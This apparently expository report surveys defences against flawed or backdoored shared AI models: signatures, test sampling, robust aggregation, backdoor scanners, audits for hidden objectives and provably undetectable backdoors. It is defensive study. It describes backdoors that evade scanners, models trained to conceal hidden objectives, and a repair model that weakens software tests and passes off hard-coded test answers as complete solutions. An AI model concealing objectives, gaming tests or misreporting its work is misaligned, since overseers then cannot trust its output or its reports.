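Signatures protect against an attacker who replaces a well-known model with an altered copy. They should do this almost perfectly if receivers check them and nobody steals the developer's identity, because there is no known practical way to make two different files with the same hash. But a signature doesn't show that the model is sound, since it is still valid if the developer planted a backdoor or overlooked an error. Google (2023) acknowledged when it began promoting signatures that signing "cannot answer every question" receivers have about a model.

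A signature also stops applying when somebody changes the model, as the title of *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) suggests. That paper is about quantized models. Most direct descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1 are quantized, and a signature on Granite itself would not cover them. Their makers can sign them, but the receiver then has to trust those makers as well as IBM.

Ancestry records list a model's base model, training data and later changes. They could help a receiver avoid a teacher that shares its student's base model, or find out that a parent model was flawed. But Sharif, who has drafted a proposal for signing every stage of a model's life, notes that the common record formats include no cryptographic proof. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) adds that there is no efficient way yet to tie a signed record of training data to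 the models trained on that data. For now, a receiver mostly has to trust the developer's account of a model's ancestry.

Receivers should also scan the files for ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that a model file can contain malicious code that runs as soon as someone loads it.

### Ordinary tests

Suppose a flaw appears on a share r of inputs and the receiver runs n random tests. Each test misses the flaw with probability 1 − r, so the chance that at least one finds it is

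1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

| Share of inputs affected | Chance that 1,000 tests find the flaw | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 3,000,000 |

If a model fails on a fraction r of inputs, a receiver needs about 3/r tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If 3,000 tests find no failures, the receiver can therefore be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than one input in 1,000. At that rate, a group of companies that repairs a million faults a year could still get up to 1,000 bad repairs. A hundred companies could split 30,000 tests by running 300 different ones each.

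The formula assumes that the tests resemble real use. If a receiver tests the repair model on random dates, 29 February comes up once in 1,461 days, and 1,000 tests have only about an even chance of including it. A tester who includes a leap day on purpose needs one test. For accidental errors, a list of awkward cases is often more useful than thousands of extra random tests.

Neither approach helps much against a backdoor, because a three-word trigger drawn from a 50,000-word vocabulary could be any of 125 trillion phrases.

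The formula also assumes that the receiver recognises failures. If the repair model weakens the software's tests in 5% of its repairs, a trial of 1,000 repairs will include about 50 such cases, but the receiver will count them all as successes unless it runs its own copy of the original tests.

### Comparing many contributions

In federated learning, many agents contribute to one model, so the server can compare their updates. Suppose five hospitals send updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 50 for the same weight. The mean is 10.8, so one faulty or dishonest hospital has ruined the result. The median, the middle value when the updates are in order, is 1.0. Robust aggregation means combining updates by a rule, such as the median, that a few extreme values can't move far. The median stays within the range of the honest updates if at least three of the five hospitals are honest.

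Small, coordinated changes can still get through. Suppose the dishonest hospital sends 1.1 instead of 50, and a sixth hospital joins it and does the same. The median rises from 1.0 to 1.05. Neither update looks suspicious, because an honest hospital also sent 1.1. If the two hospitals do this for 100 rounds, they could move the weight by 5. The honest hospitals' training would counteract the change if it made their own results worse, but a backdoor may not affect their results at all. If dishonest hospitals become the majority, they control the median.

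Robust aggregation can also discard honest work. Suppose three agents have each learned a different skill by changing a different weight, so that their updates are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median change to every weight is 0, so the combined model learns none of the skills. Similarly, an honest update from a hospital with unusual patients may look like an error to everyone else.

Egan and colleagues describe a related 2026 method by Narang and colleagues for a receiver that has several datasets for one task, a minority of which carry a hidden trait. The method relies on the consensus when the model answers, which can keep the trait from showing, but the model can still learn the trait from any one dataset. Such comparisons don't help a receiver that has been offered a single finished model.

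### Scanning for backdoors

A receiver that has a model's files can use a scanner to look for backdoors without knowing the trigger. Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally structure a chat. Backdoored models often respond by repeating pieces of the data that planted the backdoor.
2. It picks out suspicious phrases from this text.
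3. It tests whether each phrase acts like a trigger. Triggers tend to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable, and part of a trigger often works too.
4. It ranks the phrases, and the receiver can then try the likeliest ones.

According to AI News, the scanner found 88% of backdoors that produce a fixed response (36 of 41) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That catch rate would be enough to stop a flaw from spreading in the earlier example where each company offers its model to four others. But the backdoor that writes vulnerable code is harder to detect because its output is different every time. AI News reports that the scanner found working triggers for most models with this kind of backdoor, but it seems to have been tested on only six. Microsoft tested models with up to 14 billion weights and advises receivers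 to combine the scanner with other defences.

The scanner also relies on the model having memorised the data used to plant the backdoor. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorisation in their own backdoored model. Their method instead trains a clean model to match the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The clean model never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

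Haselhorst and colleagues used this difference to rank 518 groups of prompts. On a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups came first, the top ten scored between 0.30 and 0.80 for eight backdoored models, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random order. The ranking gives an auditor a good place to start looking, but the score isn't a detection rate, because some group ranks first even when the model is clean. The researchers also added a few groups related to the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include some.

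A receiver can also look for a backdoor without running the suspect model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measures how strongly fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to each token in the vocabulary, and compares this with the changes in a few clean models fine-tuned from the same base. The token that stands out most is probably part of the trigger. The method worked for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test. In a test on six clean models, the basic version wrongly flagged two, but a version that adjusts for the overall size of each model's weight changes flagged none.

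These results are impressive for such a simple check, but the two main models had fewer than 500 million weights and the task was artificial. Earlier research that Khilar cites suggests that such checks work less well on larger models. One way of checking adapters scored 1.00 for a model with 1.5 billion weights but 0.65 for one with 7 billion, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Khilar also showed that an attacker who knew about the new test could train a backdoor to evade it without weakening the backdoor. Publishing a scanner helps receivers, but it also lets attackers test their backdoors against it. Haselhorst and colleagues report that an attacker couldn't hide from their method without weakening the backdoor, but they tried only one kind of attack.

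Microsoft's scanner, the adjusted version of Khilar's method, and *TokenScanner* (2026), which checks adapters for image generators, raised no false alarms in the tests listed below. But some of the tests were very small. The sampling formula gives a scanner that wrongly flags 21% of clean models about a 5% chance of flagging none in a test of 13 such models.

| Scanner | Clean models tested | False alarms | Rate the test can't rule out, with 95% confidence |
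|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar (adjusted version) | 6 | 0 | up to 39% |
| Microsoft | 13 | 0 | up to 21% |
| *TokenScanner* | 120 for each type of attack | 0 | up to 2.5% |

When most models are sound, even a low false-alarm rate can make most of a scanner's alarms false. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models have a backdoor, and a scanner catches 88% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag about 18 backdoored models and 49 sound ones, so nearly three quarters of its alarms will be false. Scanners that suggest a trigger are more useful here, because the receiver can check an alarm by trying the trigger on the model.

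### Auditing for hidden objectives

A model with misaligned values may have no trigger to find, so auditors have to work out what it is trying to do. In 2025, Marks and colleagues had four human teams examine a model trained to exploit flaws in how training scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Three of the teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Skilled people can therefore find a hidden objective, but four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

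To make a test that researchers could repeat, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests or deferring to users who are wrong, and was trained not to admit it. Claude Haiku 4.5 then audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each audit it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

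With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool had a second model write many openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text, outside the chat format in which it had learned to hide its behaviour. Tools that examined the suspect model's internal activity helped less. For the hardest group of models, the auditor's success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools.

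One of the 14 behaviours closely resembles the repair model's bad habit. When a programming problem is impossible, the model writes code that gives the expected answers to the tests and presents it as a complete solution. One tool pointed to internal activity related to the format of programming tests, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and did not connect this activity to the behaviour.

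These rates probably overstate what a real auditor could do, because it would have to know which of its ten guesses was right. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that deliberately trained behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop by accident. On the other hand, Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and newer models would probably do better. The main results can't provide a false-alarm rate, because every model had a hidden behaviour. But one tool, meant to make models more honest, often led them to confess to misalignment they didn't have. An auditor that relied on it would probably reject many sound models.

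A receiver that distils a teacher can also look for traits in what its students learn. STIFLE, a method Egan and colleagues published in October 2026, has the teacher write datasets for several unrelated tasks and fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the weights by about the same amount for every task, while useful skills should change them by different amounts.

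STIFLE therefore looks for the most consistent change. If Δ̄ is the average weight change and S is a table of how the changes vary together across datasets, the estimated direction of the trait is

û ∝ S⁻¹Δ̄

For example, suppose three datasets change one weight by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1, and another by 2, 6 and 10. The two weights' changes are uncorrelated, so the formula divides each average change by its variance. This gives 1/0.02 = 50 for the first weight and 6/10.7 = 0.56 for the second, so the estimate points almost entirely towards the first weight, even though the second changes six times as much on average.

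The auditor can then exaggerate the change in that direction and watch how the model behaves. When Egan and colleagues did this, students mentioned the teacher's favourite animal even when asked unrelated questions, such as the capital of France. Removing the right amount of the change suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill, even on tasks not used in the estimate.

This is a promising way to find a trait without knowing what it is. But Egan and colleagues tested only animal preferences in one model with 7 billion weights. They haven't tried it on backdoors, which may not affect every dataset in the same way. The method also returns a direction even when there is no trait, so an auditor still has to judge what the exaggerated model's behaviour means. A useful test for false alarms would also give auditors teachers without a trait and count how often they reported one.

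### Backdoors that no efficient check can find

Better scanners won't find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest developer can hide some backdoors from anyone with a realistic amount of computing power. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems used in cryptography are as hard as experts believe.

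The paper's example is a bank that pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly make the model approve any application in which someone has altered the last few digits of the requested amount in a particular way.

The first result applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), but only if the receiver can't look inside it. The altered model checks each input for a valid digital signature, which only someone with the developer's secret key can produce. Without that key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered model and the original give different answers. A receiver who has the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures.

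The second result holds even if the receiver has the weights and the training data. The developer uses the standard training method on the real data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. However, Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model, including a network with a single hidden layer. Khilar cites later proofs for some image-recognition networks and for a class of deeper networks. None of these proofs covers large language models, but they give little reason to hope that a perfect scanner for language models is possible.

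The proofs are consistent with Microsoft's 88% figure because they assume an attacker who can set the weights freely. Khilar also cites an argument by Kaneko that an attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data is more limited. According to that argument, if a model can learn a backdoor from examples, someone with the weights can reconstruct it. A hospital can't rely on this argument if it doesn't trust the model's developer, who controlled both the training and the weights.

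Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three defences that don't require finding the backdoor:

- The developer can prove mathematically that it ran an agreed training method correctly, with random numbers it didn't choose. This takes much more computation than training alone, and it works only if the receiver knows which method and data it wants.
- The receiver can add random noise to each input. The bank could change every requested amount slightly, which would scramble the hidden signal. But it has to know roughly how large the signal is, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger one.
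- The receiver can train the model further. This may disrupt some backdoors, but the ones based on digital signatures can be built to survive it.

### Limiting adoption

Some flaws will get past every check, so receivers also need to limit the damage. They can release a new model to a few users first, keep the old model as a backup, accept models only from parties they trust, or rely more on a model as it performs well in use.

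The sampling formula gives a rough idea of how long a trial should last. If ten companies each use the new model for 300 repairs a day, they make 3,000 repairs a day and have a 95% chance of encountering a flaw that appears in one in 10,000 repairs within ten days. They also have to notice the flaw, which may take longer if it is a security hole. Choosing companies that do different kinds of work helps, because ten similar companies may never encounter a flaw that affects a different kind of company. No published experiment seems to measure how much harm staged adoption of AI models prevents.

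A company that saved the complete old model file can restore it exactly, and can use the signed hash to confirm that it has the right one. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that nobody can precisely reverse a change to a model's weights, whereas agents can undo changes to written notes or instructions. An agent that keeps training a single copy therefore can't subtract one bad lesson from everything it has learned since. Restoring the old file loses any improvements made since it was saved, and the company still has to find and correct the new model's bad repairs.

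Trusted circles, which Soltoggio and colleagues suggested, reduce the risk of sabotage. Signatures make these circles practical because an agent can refuse any model that a member hasn't signed. Circles protect less against honest mistakes. If each of ten members independently has a 2% chance of passing on a flawed model, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them will. Members may also unknowingly pass on flaws in models they adopted from outside the circle. There seems to be no direct test of how much safer a circle makes its members.

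In some systems, agents check shared knowledge by using it. In Mozilla.ai's *cq*, coding agents look up what other agents have learned, confirm advice that works and flag advice that is out of date, and people can review the entries. *cq* is a working prototype, but its developers have published no measurements of how well this filters out bad advice. Confirmations are weaker evidence if the agents run on the same model, because they tend to make the same mistakes. For shared models, a record of successful use would be good evidence that a model is free of common flaws, but almost no evidence that it is free of a backdoor.

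Agents that share skills instead of weights are easier to supervise, because people can read what the agents exchange. In Yang, Yao and colleagues' *FederatedSkill* (2026), agents send a server short proposals to add, edit or delete a written skill. The server adapts these for each agent and records the reason for every change. In tests, these personal libraries did 12.2% better on average than a single shared library. They might stop a bad skill from reaching every agent in the same form, but the 12.2% measures usefulness, not safety.

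A record of changes is only useful if something checks the changes before they take effect. Lin and colleagues studied Hermes, a system in which agents rewrite their own notes and tools, and found that its security scanner blocked only one of 40 harmful changes. A group could test how well its own limits work by planting a harmless flaw in a shared model, such as an odd greeting in one reply out of 10,000. It could count how many agents adopted the model before anyone reported the greeting, and how many were still using the model a month later.
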